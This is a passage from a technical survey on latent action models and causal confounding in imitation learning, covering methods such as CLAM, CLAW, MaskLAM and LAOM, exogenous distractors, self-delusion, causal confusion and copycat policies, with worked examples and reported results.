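Robot arms are the main argument on the other side. A movement of 1 centimetre and one of 1.4 centimetres may have to share a code in a short list, and the difference can decide whether a peg goes into a hole. Liang, Czempin and colleagues (2025), in *CLAM*, kept the codes continuous. They also trained the decoder, which turns codes into commands, at the same time as the inverse model. Labelled examples alternate with unlabelled ones during training, and the loss becomes

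reconstruction error + β × decoding error

so that the labels influence what the codes look like. The labelled examples don't have to show the task done well. Even random movements worked.

Liang and colleagues tried each change separately and together on four simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg and putting an object on a shelf. These are the average success rates:

| | Decoder trained afterwards | Decoder trained jointly |
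|---|---|---|
| Discrete codes | 16% | 15% |
| Continuous codes | 23% | 74% |

Making the codes continuous added seven points by itself, and joint training added nothing to discrete codes, so almost all of the gain came from combining the two. Lachapelle's theorem is about what video alone can determine, and CLAM's codes depend on labels, so this result challenges him less than it first appears to. If anything, the 23% supports his worry that continuous codes learned by reconstruction are hard to translate. When labels guide the training, continuous codes can represent fine differences that a short list of discrete codes can't.

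On a real robot arm, CLAM closed a microwave door in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 for an inverse model trained only on the labelled data. Liang and colleagues also checked for shortcuts by comparing the forward model's error with the error from repeating the first frame. The forward model's error was lower, so its predictions captured some of the change between frames. But a latent action that contained a copy of the next frame would also pass this test, so the arm's success is better evidence against copying.

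Researchers still use both quantized and continuous codes. *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (2026) quantizes its codes to limit the information they carry. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) uses continuous codes and adapts a single pretrained video model into both the inverse and the forward model. During training, most methods evaluate a code on one transition at a time, whereas *ReLAP* (2026) applies a sequence of codes to the model's own predictions, so a code has to stay useful after small errors have built up.

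### CLAW: removing the copy

*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) keeps the codes continuous, learns them without labels, and directly discourages copying. Its forward model predicts the next frame twice, once from the first frame and the code, and once from the code alone. If the code alone is enough to predict the next frame, it must contain much of that frame. Training therefore adjusts the inverse model to make the code-only prediction worse while keeping the other accurate. A code for "left" can still be learned, because it contains no information about how the rest of the picture looks. The penalty on copying starts near zero and increases gradually, so that the forward model learns to rely on the code first and doesn't start ignoring it.

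Ayalew and colleagues tested the result by planning. The learner searched for a sequence of codes that the forward model predicted would lead to a goal image, then translated each code by finding the most similar one in a small set of labelled clips. These are the success rates in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and in three Procgen games:

| | Crafter | Jumper | Climber | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
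| LAPO (discrete codes) | 47% | 58% | 53% | 48% |
| CLAW without the pressure against copying | 27% | 35% | 38% | 25% |
| CLAW | 68% | 63% | 60% | 57% |

All four games have a small set of discrete controls, which ought to favour discrete codes. CLAW's continuous codes performed worse than LAPO's discrete codes in every game without the pressure, but better in every game with it. This suggests that the choice between discrete and continuous codes matters less than whether something prevents the code from carrying the wrong information. The comparison with LAPO is imperfect because the two systems also use different forward models.

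Some copying remains. Ayalew and colleagues measured it by swapping codes between scenes in which the player had pressed the same key, then comparing the prediction errors before and after the swap. A code that works equally well in every scene scores 0, and a code that is just the next frame scores 1. CLAW scored between 0.17 and 0.51 in the four games, and LAPO between 0.35 and 0.68. A low score can be misleading by itself, because a forward model that ignores the code also scores near 0. This happened to some extent in the version without the pressure, whose predictions depended only weakly on the code.

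CLAW also learned from videos of people handling household objects, and its codes were then used to pretrain a real robot arm. Compared with training on the robot's labelled data alone, this raised average progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.65 to 0.85 for pushing a packet of noodles, but only from 0.85 to 0.88 for sorting a bottle into the right bin.

CLAW learns what changes look like but not which ones the environment allows, so its forward model can generate impossible futures. In a platform game, for example, it might predict that "right" carries the character through a wall if nobody in the recordings ever walks into one. Ayalew and colleagues call this CLAW's main limitation and say video world models share it. They expect that fixing it will require the learner to act in the environment as well as watch.

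## Changes that the actor did not cause

So far, only the claw has moved in the claw machine's video. Suppose the machine stands in front of a window, with trams passing outside in both directions. Moving the claw changes 200 pixels, while a passing tram changes 3,000, each by a similar amount. One frame doesn't show which way the claw or the tram is about to go, so the forward model needs the code to predict both movements. If the code has room for only one, describing the tram removes 15 times as much error as describing the claw.

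The tram's movement is an exogenous change, meaning one that would have happened whatever the player did, while the claw's movement is a controllable change. The training loss adds up errors over the whole picture and has no term for what caused each change. Bu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *LAOF*, point out that LAPO therefore implicitly assumes that the agent's actions cause every change between frames. This assumption nearly holds for video of a robot arm in front of a blank wall, but ordinary video also contains traffic, shadows, other people and camera shake.

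### A linear model of the problem

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, reduced latent-action training to a form they could solve exactly. Each observation is a list of numbers, and the next observation is

o′ = o + q + e

where q is the controllable change and e the exogenous change. The inverse and forward models are both linear:

z = Co + Do′

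ô′ = Ao + Bz

Here z is the code, ô′ is the predicted observation, and training chooses the matrices A, B, C and D. Substituting gives the prediction error:

o′ − ô′ = (I − A − BC − BD)o + (I − BD)(q + e)

where I is the identity matrix. Assume for now that the changes are uncorrelated with the current observation. Training can then choose A so that the first term disappears, which leaves this quantity to minimise:

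average of ‖(I − BD)(q + e)‖²

D compresses the total change into the code, and B expands it again. Finding the compression that loses the least is a standard problem called principal component analysis (PCA). The solution keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the loss is the variance of the directions it drops. Since q and e enter only as a sum, what the code records depends on how much each of them varies, regardless of whether the player caused it.

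For example, suppose the observation is two numbers, the positions of the claw and the tram. Their movements are unrelated, with a variance of 1 for the claw and 4 for the tram. The code is a single number.

| What the code records | Error left in the claw | Error left in the tram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claw's movement | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| An equal mix of the two | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| The tram's movement | 1 | 0 | 1 |

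The best code records the tram and contains no information about which button the player pressed. A two-number code could store both movements and bring the error to zero. But it could just as well store their sum and difference, so the learner still couldn't identify which part was the action.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which actions and exogenous changes each had eight dimensions. When the exogenous changes had twice the standard deviation of the controllable ones, as the tram does here, the code recorded the exogenous changes first, and codes of every size included some of them. When the exogenous changes had half the standard deviation, the code recorded the actions first.

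A tram concentrates its variance in a few directions, as an action does. Grain from a camera sensor does less harm because it adds the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't change which directions vary most. In the simulations, the code still captured the actions almost perfectly when such evenly spread noise was half as strong as the signal.

The loss also lets the code include part of the current frame, because the forward model can subtract it. Zhang and colleagues prove that random alterations fix this if the inverse model receives both frames with the same alteration and the forward model works with a different one. Some systems use random crops in this way. But cropping doesn't remove the tram's movement, because the tram also moves across the cropped picture.

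The linear model is far simpler than the systems it represents, which use deep networks and often quantize their codes. Changes in real pixels also don't always add together, because the claw hides part of any tram that passes behind it.

### Why skilled play makes worse training data

The calculation assumed that changes are uncorrelated with the current observation. Skilled players break this assumption because they choose their moves by looking at where the claw is. Zhang and colleagues split each action into a part that the observation determines and a random remainder. The forward model can predict the first part without the code, so the code only has to represent the remainder.

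Suppose the trams move less, with a variance of 0.25. If players press buttons at random, the claw's movements have a larger variance, 1, so a one-number code records the claw. But if skilled players head for the best toy, so that the claw's position predicts 80% of the variance in its movements, only 0.2 remains unpredicted. That is less than the trams' 0.25, so the code records the trams.

In the simulations, the more predictable the player was, the less information the code contained about the action. Zhang and colleagues recommend data from more random behaviour, and suggest that expert recordings alone may not be enough. Behavioural cloning, however, needs good demonstrations, because it copies whatever it is given. One solution is to use different recordings for learning the codes and training the policy. Bu and colleagues, for example, allow partly failed demonstrations for the first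 stage but want good ones for the second.

### Exogenous block processes

Theorists describe the same split without assuming that changes add up. In an exogenous block Markov decision process, the hidden state has two parts. The endogenous part, s, responds to actions. The exogenous part, ξ, changes by itself:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) p(ξ′ | ξ)

The two parts start out independent, and together they produce the observation. "Block" refers to the further assumption that each observation could have come from only one hidden state. In the arcade, s covers the claw and the toys, and ξ covers the trams.

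Many ordinary situations don't fit the definition, which requires that the actor can't affect the background and that the background can't affect what the actor is working on. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* also assumes that the demonstrator chooses actions based only on s. A player who stops to watch a tram violates this assumption, as does anyone who acts on information that the learner lacks.

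Misra and colleagues' mazes fit the definition, with the agent's maze as s and all the others as ξ. Their theorem also puts a number on the difficulty. Suppose a learner compresses video into a fixed set of states, then uses those states to learn a task by practice. To get within ε of the best possible total reward in the hardest cases, it needs more than

2^(1/(4ε) − 1)

states. For ε = 0.05 that is 16, but for ε = 0.01 it is about 17 million. With action labels, the cost of learning the same tasks grows only polynomially. Misra and colleagues say that the result applies to latent actions too.

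They also tested the idea by drawing ten moving diamonds over a simple navigation game. When the diamonds followed predictable paths, a representation trained to predict future frames led to much weaker play. One trained to recognise which frames came from the same recording failed completely, probably because it could match frames using the diamonds alone. A method that used action labels still worked. Diamonds that jumped at random did little harm, much as sensor grain did little harm in the linear model.

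A model can sometimes learn what the agent's actions do despite a busy background. Misra and colleagues suggest that if a scene contains many people, remembering them all may exceed the model's capacity, so that following the agent is the most efficient way to improve predictions. In PCA terms, the crowd has high total variance but little variance in any one direction.

### How the next background gets into the code

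*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* proves that, in the linear model, the best code must contain information about the next exogenous state, ξ′. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the best code contains nothing about ξ′.
2. The forward model receives only the current observation and the code, so its prediction can't vary with ξ′.
3. The real next observation does vary with ξ′, which leaves some error.
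4. Keep the forward model, but replace the inverse model with one that writes this missing part into the code, as far as the forward model can use it. The error falls, so the original code wasn't the best one.

The proof requires exogenous changes to vary in every direction of the observation, including those that the actor moves. The example with quiet trams and random players, where the best one-number code recorded only the claw, doesn't contradict the proof because those trams never altered the claw's number. The condition is more plausible in real video, where camera shake and changes of light also alter the actor's pixels.

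The paper also tested a trained model, LAPA, on videos of a robot arm. A companion dataset contains the same movements with a different, simulated arm drawn over the original. The inverse model received the original first frame and the second frame from the companion dataset. The forward model then used the resulting code and the original first frame to predict the second frame. If the code held only the movement, the prediction should show the original arm after moving.

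The prediction looked like the altered frame instead. The measure was PSNR, which expresses the similarity of two images in decibels. A drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

| Comparison | Drop | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped code against normal reconstruction, both judged by the original next frame | 7.3 dB | The prediction no longer matches the original arm (about five times the squared error) |
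| Swapped code against reconstruction from two altered frames, both judged by the altered next frame | 1.9 dB | The prediction matches the altered arm almost as well as if the model had started from it |
| Reconstruction of altered frames against reconstruction of original ones | 1.4 dB | Unfamiliar-looking arms account for only a small loss |

Together, the first two drops show that the code carried the arm's appearance from the second frame into the prediction. The test is artificial, because a robot's arm doesn't change to a different model between frames. It shows that the code can carry information about appearance, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the code ordinary backgrounds take up.

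### A few action labels during training

Most tests of remedies use the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies hop, run or walk in front of moving videos while the camera shakes and the body's colour varies. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) found that LAPO did worse there than cloning the behaviour in the few labelled recordings available.

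Their own version, LAOM, uses codes of 8,192 numbers instead of 128. It also predicts learned features instead of pixels, and infers codes from frames up to ten steps apart. A simple linear decoder recovered the true actions from these codes about eight times as accurately as from LAPO's, yet the resulting policies were only slightly better than ones cloned from the labelled recordings. A large code has room for both the tram and the claw, so a decoder can pick out the claw, but the policy has to predict the whole code, including the tram.

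Using the labels earlier helped most. LAPO uses them only in its final step, whereas Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels while still learning the codes, as CLAM does. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, the policies scored 44% as high as a policy cloned from all the true actions. The codes could also be smaller, since cutting them from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels, compared with 63% without.

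Training with labels favours any feature that predicts the action in the labelled clips. If trams happened to go left whenever players pressed left in those clips, the tram would predict the action as well as the claw does. The method therefore assumes that changes the actor did not cause are unrelated to the labelled actions, and that actions look the same in the unlabelled video. Zhang and colleagues' supporting proof relies on both assumptions. The second one matters in practice. When Nikulin and colleagues learned codes mostly from three simulated bodies and used labels from a fourth, the result was no better than cloning the fourth body's labelled recordings alone.

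### Masks and optical flow

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, replaced action labels with an outline of the actor. Somebody draws a box around the actor in the first frame, and a general-purpose segmentation model, SAM 2.1, then tracks which pixels belong to it. Their method, MaskLAM, counts prediction errors only on those pixels:

‖M ⊙ (ô′ − o′)‖² / (number of actor pixels)

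M is 1 on the actor and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Describing the tram can no longer reduce the loss.

LAOF uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between two frames. A pretrained model computes the flow, and the code has to predict both the flow and the next frame. A motionless background has no flow, so it is filtered out. When things other than the actor move, Bu and colleagues add a mask based on a written description of the actor.

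Fechner and colleagues compared the approaches on four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. In the table, an action error of 1 equals the error from guessing the average action.

| Method | Extra information | Action error | Score (demonstrator = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.51 | 8% |
| LAOF | Optical flow and masks | 0.51 | 9% |
| MaskLAM | Masks from SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 36% |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 action labels | 0.22 | 57% |

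Masks made the actions almost as easy to recover as labels did, but labels gave better policies. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained with labels are more reliable when a policy drifts into unfamiliar states.

Flow did better in Bu and colleagues' own tests. In four Procgen games, it raised the accuracy of recovered actions by 16 percentage points over LAPO, while LAOM with labels for 1% of the data raised it by 13. On simulated robot tasks with still backgrounds, flow raised success by 4 points, and the labels raised it by 9.

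MaskLAM assumes that all of an action's effects appear on the actor's pixels and that nothing else changes those pixels. A mask around a person's hands leaves out the lid they are turning. Fechner and colleagues keep the whole frame as input so that the model can use such objects, but errors on the lid still don't count. Extending the mask to the lid requires already knowing that the hands affect it, which is part of what the learner is supposed to find out. The mask can also include motion that no action caused, such as that of a commuter on an escalator.

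Using flow to infer actions assumes that the actor caused whatever moved and that stronger actions produce more motion. But tightening a grip produces almost no motion, and a camera on the actor's head or wrist makes the entire room appear to move. Bu and colleagues say that LAOF doesn't yet handle video from such cameras.

### Several cameras and pretrained features

If two cameras film the same moment, they record the same action but different camera shake. *MVP-LAM* (2026) infers a code from one camera's frames and uses it to predict the other camera's next frame. Details specific to one viewpoint don't help with that prediction, so training tends to keep them out of the code. In the linear model, this training keeps changes that are correlated across both recordings.

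The method relies on the unstated assumption that whatever the two recordings share is the action. This works for shake in one camera, which is absent from the other recording. But when a cloud darkens the kitchen, the change appears in both recordings and is counted as action, just as a turning lid would be.

Pretrained image features work differently. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* splits the average strength of exogenous change into two factors:

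average of ‖e‖² = (how often the background changes) × (average squared shift in the features when it does)

The learner can't control the first factor, but it can choose features that reduce the second. DINOv2, a widely used image model, often gives more weight to objects than to background texture. Using its features assumes that the actor controls the parts of the image to which the model gives the most weight.

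The paper trained LAPA's latent-action model from scratch on real robot video with each kind of remedy and repeated the swap test. A positive number in the last column means the prediction looked more like the altered frame.

| Training | Error in recovering the arm's movement | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 | +0.7 dB |
| With action labels | 0.12 | −4.0 dB |
| Codes exchanged between paired recordings | 0.36 | −3.2 dB |
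| DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.4 dB |

All three remedies kept the arm's appearance out of the codes, but only labels made the movement easy to recover from them. None of the codes predicted wrist rotation or the gripper better than guessing the average.

*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case where the assumption about features fails. One existing method trains codes to match changes in the features of a pretrained video model. On one dataset of real robot video, where the arm is usually the main thing moving, the method cut the error in recovering movements from 0.59 to 0.35. In the Distracting Control Suite, where the background video fills most of the frame, it gave no improvement on most tasks, because changes in the features contained no linear information about the action.

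Xie and colleagues also froze either the body's motion or the background's and measured how much the code changed. The background accounted for these shares of the total response:

| Method | Background's share |
|---|---|
| LAPO | 76% |
| LAOM with optical flow | 44% |
| LAOM | 40% |
| LAOM with labels | 25–27% |
| MaskLAM | 19% |
| Agent-State LAM | 9% |

Agent-State LAM is their own method and uses no labels, masks or flow. It compresses each frame into a short description, then trains the description to identify its frame among neighbouring ones. The comparison can match details anywhere in the picture. A wall or the colour of a robot's arm appears in all the neighbouring frames, so it doesn't help identify one of them, but the arm's pose does.

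This also relies on the actor's pose changing more distinctively from frame to frame than anything else. A digital clock counting seconds behind the robot would violate that assumption, because its display would identify frames very well. On the robot dataset mentioned above, the method reduced the error to 0.33, while training on true actions reduced it to 0.17.

### A second person in the frame

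The problem is harder when the exogenous change comes from another person doing something similar than when it comes from a tram, which doesn't look or move like a claw. Suppose the learner is meant to learn from Ann, who is opening a jar while Bob chops onions beside her. Bob's arm moves faster and across more of the picture, so in the linear model a small code would record his movement rather than hers.

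Most of the remedies don't help. Optical flow picks up both people, both appear in the footage from two cameras, and pretrained features represent them in much the same way. Bob's pose identifies a frame at least as well as Ann's does. A mask works if somebody draws the box around Ann, and labels work if they record Ann's actions, but both rely on a person to supply information from outside the video.

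Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, argue that video alone offers no principled basis for that choice. They write the physical change as F(s, a, ξ), where ξ now stands for all the uncontrolled causes, and point out that different causes can produce the same result:

F(s, a, ξ) = F(s, a′, ξ′)

If the jar slides two centimetres along the counter, Ann may have pushed it or Bob may have pulled it. When their hands are hidden, even a perfect record of the jar's movement doesn't show which.

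One response is to give each moving thing its own code. Kim describes models that do this, noting that one code is not enough for a scene with several moving things. Ann and Bob would then have separate codes, but nothing in the video would show which of them the learner should imitate. Fechner and colleagues suggest that separate masks could serve the same purpose, but leave this to future work.

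Nam and colleagues avoid dividing the scene into objects, because some changes involve several objects at once. Their method first learns a vocabulary of small local changes, such as an edge shifting sideways, and then combines the ones it finds into a code. A decoder trained on 32 labelled recordings learns which changes correspond to the action. It recovered actions more accurately than a decoder using LAPO's codes. But the main experiments used a single simulated body in front of background videos, so they don't show how well the method would work with Ann and Bob.

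Comparing recordings, as CRAFT does, could identify Ann's part without labels if different people took turns opening jars while Bob chopped as usual. It wouldn't work if Bob put down his knife to help whenever somebody struggled with a lid, because he would no longer be exogenous.

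## Hidden reasons behind the demonstrator's choices

A learner that recovers every action label correctly can still be wrong about what the actions do. This can happen if the demonstrator acted on information that the recording doesn't contain, as with the clinic's treatment records.

### A prize in one of two boxes

*Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 report by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, uses a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Somebody tells the demonstrator where the prize is, so she always opens the right box. A camera records which box she opens and what comes out, but not what she heard beforehand. After 1,000 games, the record might look like this:

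| | Games | Prizes | Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opened the left box | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| She opened the right box | 500 | 500 | 0 |

In the table, every label is correct and the left box always yields a prize. But a learner that has to choose without being told where the prize is will find one in the left box only half the time.

The learner wouldn't discover the mistake by watching more games. The 2021 report also considers a game in which the player chooses first and the choice determines where the prize goes. That game would produce the same record, but in it, opening the left box really would guarantee a prize. To tell the two games apart, the learner has to know whether the prize's location influenced the choice or the choice influenced the location.

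Ortega (2024), in *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, gives formulas for the difference. Let x be the action, y the outcome and θ the hidden factor behind the demonstrator's choice, which here is the prize's location. Since θ influences both x and y, it is a confounder. An observer of the demonstrator sees

P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(y | x, θ) R(x, θ), where R(x, θ) = P(x, θ) / (P(x) P(θ))

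This is ordinary conditional probability, because P(θ) R(x, θ) is just P(θ | x), the probability of θ given her choice. When the learner chooses without knowing θ, its choice carries no information about θ. R is then 1 everywhere, which leaves

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(y | x, θ)

For opening the left box, the terms are:

| Where the prize is | P(θ) | Chance of a prize from the left box | R, demonstrator chooses | R, learner chooses |
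|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

P(prize | left) = 0.5 × 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(left)) = 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0.5

If the demonstrator sometimes misheard and opened the right box only 80% of the time, the two values of R would be 1.6 and 0.4. The demonstrator would get a prize in 80% of the recorded games, but the learner would still get a prize in only half of its own.

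Recordings of an uninformed player would give the correct answer, but pooling them with recordings of informed players can make Schur's method for learning from several demonstrators give a wrong one. If Ann knows where the prize is and Bob doesn't, Ann wins every time she opens the left box, and Bob wins half the time. The same action then has different results for different people, which violates the exclusion restriction.

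### Treating one's own choice as evidence

The hidden factor causes another problem when a robot does whatever a model predicts the demonstrator would do next, and the model has learned to make that prediction from everything that has happened so far. In the box game, the model gives each box a probability of 50%, so the robot picks one at random, say the left. The model then adds "opened left" to its history. In every recording where the demonstrator opened the left box, the prize was there, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty. The 2021 report calls this error self-delusion.

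Opening the box corrects the error in a single game, but in a longer one it can build up. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. A learner that doesn't know starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best. After it pulls lever 3 once, the probability that lever 3 is the best becomes:

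| | Lever 3 pays | Lever 3 doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the pull as evidence | 82% | 33% |
| Counting only the result | 43% | 8% |

A demonstrator is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so treating the pull as evidence multiplies the odds that the lever is best by six. Seeing the lever lose divides those odds by only three. The learner therefore becomes more confident that lever 3 is best even when it loses.

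The 2021 report simulated a game of this kind for 20 rounds, three times with each way of counting. When the learner counted its own pulls, it chose one wrong lever in 19 of 20 rounds in the first run, settled on the best lever in the second, and mostly chose another wrong lever in the third. When it counted only the results, it tried more levers early and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

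The correction is to treat the learner's past actions as interventions. If π_D is the demonstrator's policy, the mistaken learner calculates

p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) π_D(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

and the corrected one drops the last factor:

p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ)

The corrected learner then draws a value of θ from this distribution and acts as the demonstrator would if θ had that value. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the correction matters most when the demonstrator's actions are predictable and the environment is noisy, because most of the apparent evidence then comes from the dropped factor.

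A live demonstrator makes the corrected policy easier to learn. The learner acts, and the demonstrator says which action she would have taken. Training uses her answer only as the target, and the game continues from the learner's action. This resembles DAgger, an established algorithm in which a demonstrator labels the situations the learner gets into.

A learner can't test its own choices in a recording. If the recording shows the left box being opened, it doesn't show what would have happened with the right one. Switching to a recording that starts with the right box doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. The 2021 report describes learning from recordings alone as an open problem that no amount of data would solve without assumptions about the hidden factor.

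Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, studies a mix of demonstration and practice, using the example of a cook who learns beside a chef. Sometimes the chef does the next step and sometimes the learner has to, and the learner can't predict which. If an idealised learner never counts its own steps as evidence, the expected number of times it departs far from what the chef would have done is finite. Nobody could build this learner, because it considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the kitchen, but the result shows that demonstrations mixed with practice can be enough in principle.

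### When no correction is needed

If the two boxes are made of glass, the learner can see what the demonstrator knew. More generally, suppose the visible context C fixes the hidden factor, so that θ = f(C). Then

P(y | x, C) = P(y | do(x), C)

Once C is known, θ has only one possible value, so the choice of x can't reveal anything more about it. Ortega notes that imitation research usually assumes this implicitly. It holds, for example, when the demonstrator's policy depends only on a state that the learner can also see. If the learner's observations nearly determine θ, the assumption holds approximately and self-delusion does little damage.

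The equation covers only actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes in that context. If the boxes are glass, she never opens the one with the frog. The learner can use the recordings to predict correctly what happens when it opens the box with the prize, but they contain no example of opening the other box.

A demonstrator may know things that the learner doesn't, such as a forecast of ice, but some influences are hidden from both. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) illustrates the difference with airline tickets. Staff set a profit margin using their knowledge of holidays and events, which are missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know either, then change the final price. Because the staff took holidays and events into account, the learner should try to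 infer them from past prices, but it shouldn't copy the price changes caused by operating costs.

One method uses older records as an instrumental variable. Costs from long enough ago are unrelated to today's, so today's cost fluctuations can't explain whatever old records predict about today's prices. The method beat earlier causal methods in simulated tasks. It requires a known limit on how long the fluctuations last, and it assumes that they add to the intended action.

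### Causal confusion

A learner can also pick out the wrong cue when the recording does contain the demonstrator's reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings from inside the car, the light predicts braking very well because it stays on until the driver releases the brake. A policy cloned from these recordings may learn to brake when the light is on. If it does, it won't brake for pedestrians when it drives the car itself, because the light is off until it brakes.

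Here the learner is wrong about why the demonstrator acted, whereas in the box game it is wrong about what the action does. The relevant quantity is p(a | do(s)), the probability that the demonstrator would take action a if something else set the state to s. For example, switching on the dashboard light by hand wouldn't make a driver brake.

To test for the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations of five tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the game Pong. Only one version included the demonstrator's previous action in the observations, which in Pong appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both sets of networks predicted the demonstrator's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. But when they controlled the task themselves, the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to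 do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's recent path as an input:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
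| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The usual check on a cloned policy, its accuracy on held-out demonstrations, would therefore select the worse driver.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network to act on any subset of the n inputs, which covers all 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. During training, a random mask hides some of the inputs, and the network receives the mask and the visible inputs. Afterwards, the learner either tries different masks in the environment and keeps the one that earns the most reward, or asks the demonstrator what to do in situations where different masks lead to different actions. On the hopping robot, trying masks took tens of attempts to reach the performance that GAIL reached after about 1,500. The method needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant cues, and evidence that the recordings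 don't contain, either rewards or answers from the demonstrator.

The demonstrator's gaze is another source of evidence. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze recordings to steer a policy's attention towards the parts of the image that mattered to the demonstrators.

### Policies that repeat themselves

The most common misleading cue is the demonstrator's own previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 300 time steps and then accelerates for 300. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action correctly predicts her next one at every step except when the light changes. But if that policy drives the car, the car stays at the light forever. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

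Wen and colleagues tested it on six simulated robots, giving each policy the robot's joint positions but not its velocities. A policy given two successive frames can infer the velocities, but also the previous action. They then measured how well the past nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the cloned policies' actions were more predictable than the demonstrators'. For the hopping robot, the cloned policy's prediction error was an eighth of the demonstrator's. Some cloned policies never got the running robot moving.

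To fix this, they train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to make that as hard as possible. The second network also receives the current action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. The table gives average scores for five of the robots.

| | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Demonstrator |
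|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah (runner) | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The second frame usually helped, so the main harm from copying here was that the policy benefited too little from the extra information. The remedy recovered much of the missing benefit except on the humanoid, where every method that learned only from recordings did badly. Wen and colleagues report that improvements on tasks with camera images were not yet significant.

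Removing one cue can leave a policy with others that work equally well. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy copied its previous velocity command. Withholding that command made the policy rely on the drone's measured velocity instead.

A copycat and a self-deluded learner can look identical from outside because both keep repeating their own actions, but their errors differ. In the slot machine game, the demonstrator's past pulls are evidence about the best lever, and the self-deluded learner wrongly treats its own pulls as evidence too. At the traffic light, the driver never chose an action because of the previous one.

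### When imitation can succeed despite hidden factors

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when a learner can match a demonstrator without seeing everything she sees. Its example is drone footage of a motorway. Drivers respond to the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show those lights. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver uses the light to decide when to accelerate and always earns the full reward of 1. In situations that look the same from above, she accelerates half the time. A policy cloned from the footage also accelerates half the time, but without regard to the light, so it earns 0.5 on average.

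Their condition uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
2. Look for a set Z of things the learner can observe before acting, such that the action and the outcome are independent given Z in the diagram that remains.

Deleting the action's own effects from the diagram leaves only the links between action and outcome that come from something else, such as a shared cause. If observing a set of variables Z blocks all of these links, the learner can copy P(x | Z), the demonstrator's action probabilities given Z, and its outcomes will have the same distribution as hers. If no such set exists, the diagram can't guarantee that any policy learned from the recordings will match her outcomes. In the box game, the prize's location influences both the choice and the outcome, and nothing visible blocks that link. If the boxes were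 glass, the learner could see the location and use it as Z. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to a series of actions.

If nothing hidden influences the demonstrator's choice, a learner can get her results by copying it, without observing the outcome or knowing what the action does. If she uses information the learner lacks, the learner may not match her even if it knows what each action does. For example, a learner could know for certain that each of two boxes gives a prize half the time, and it would still win half as often as a demonstrator who knows where the prize is.

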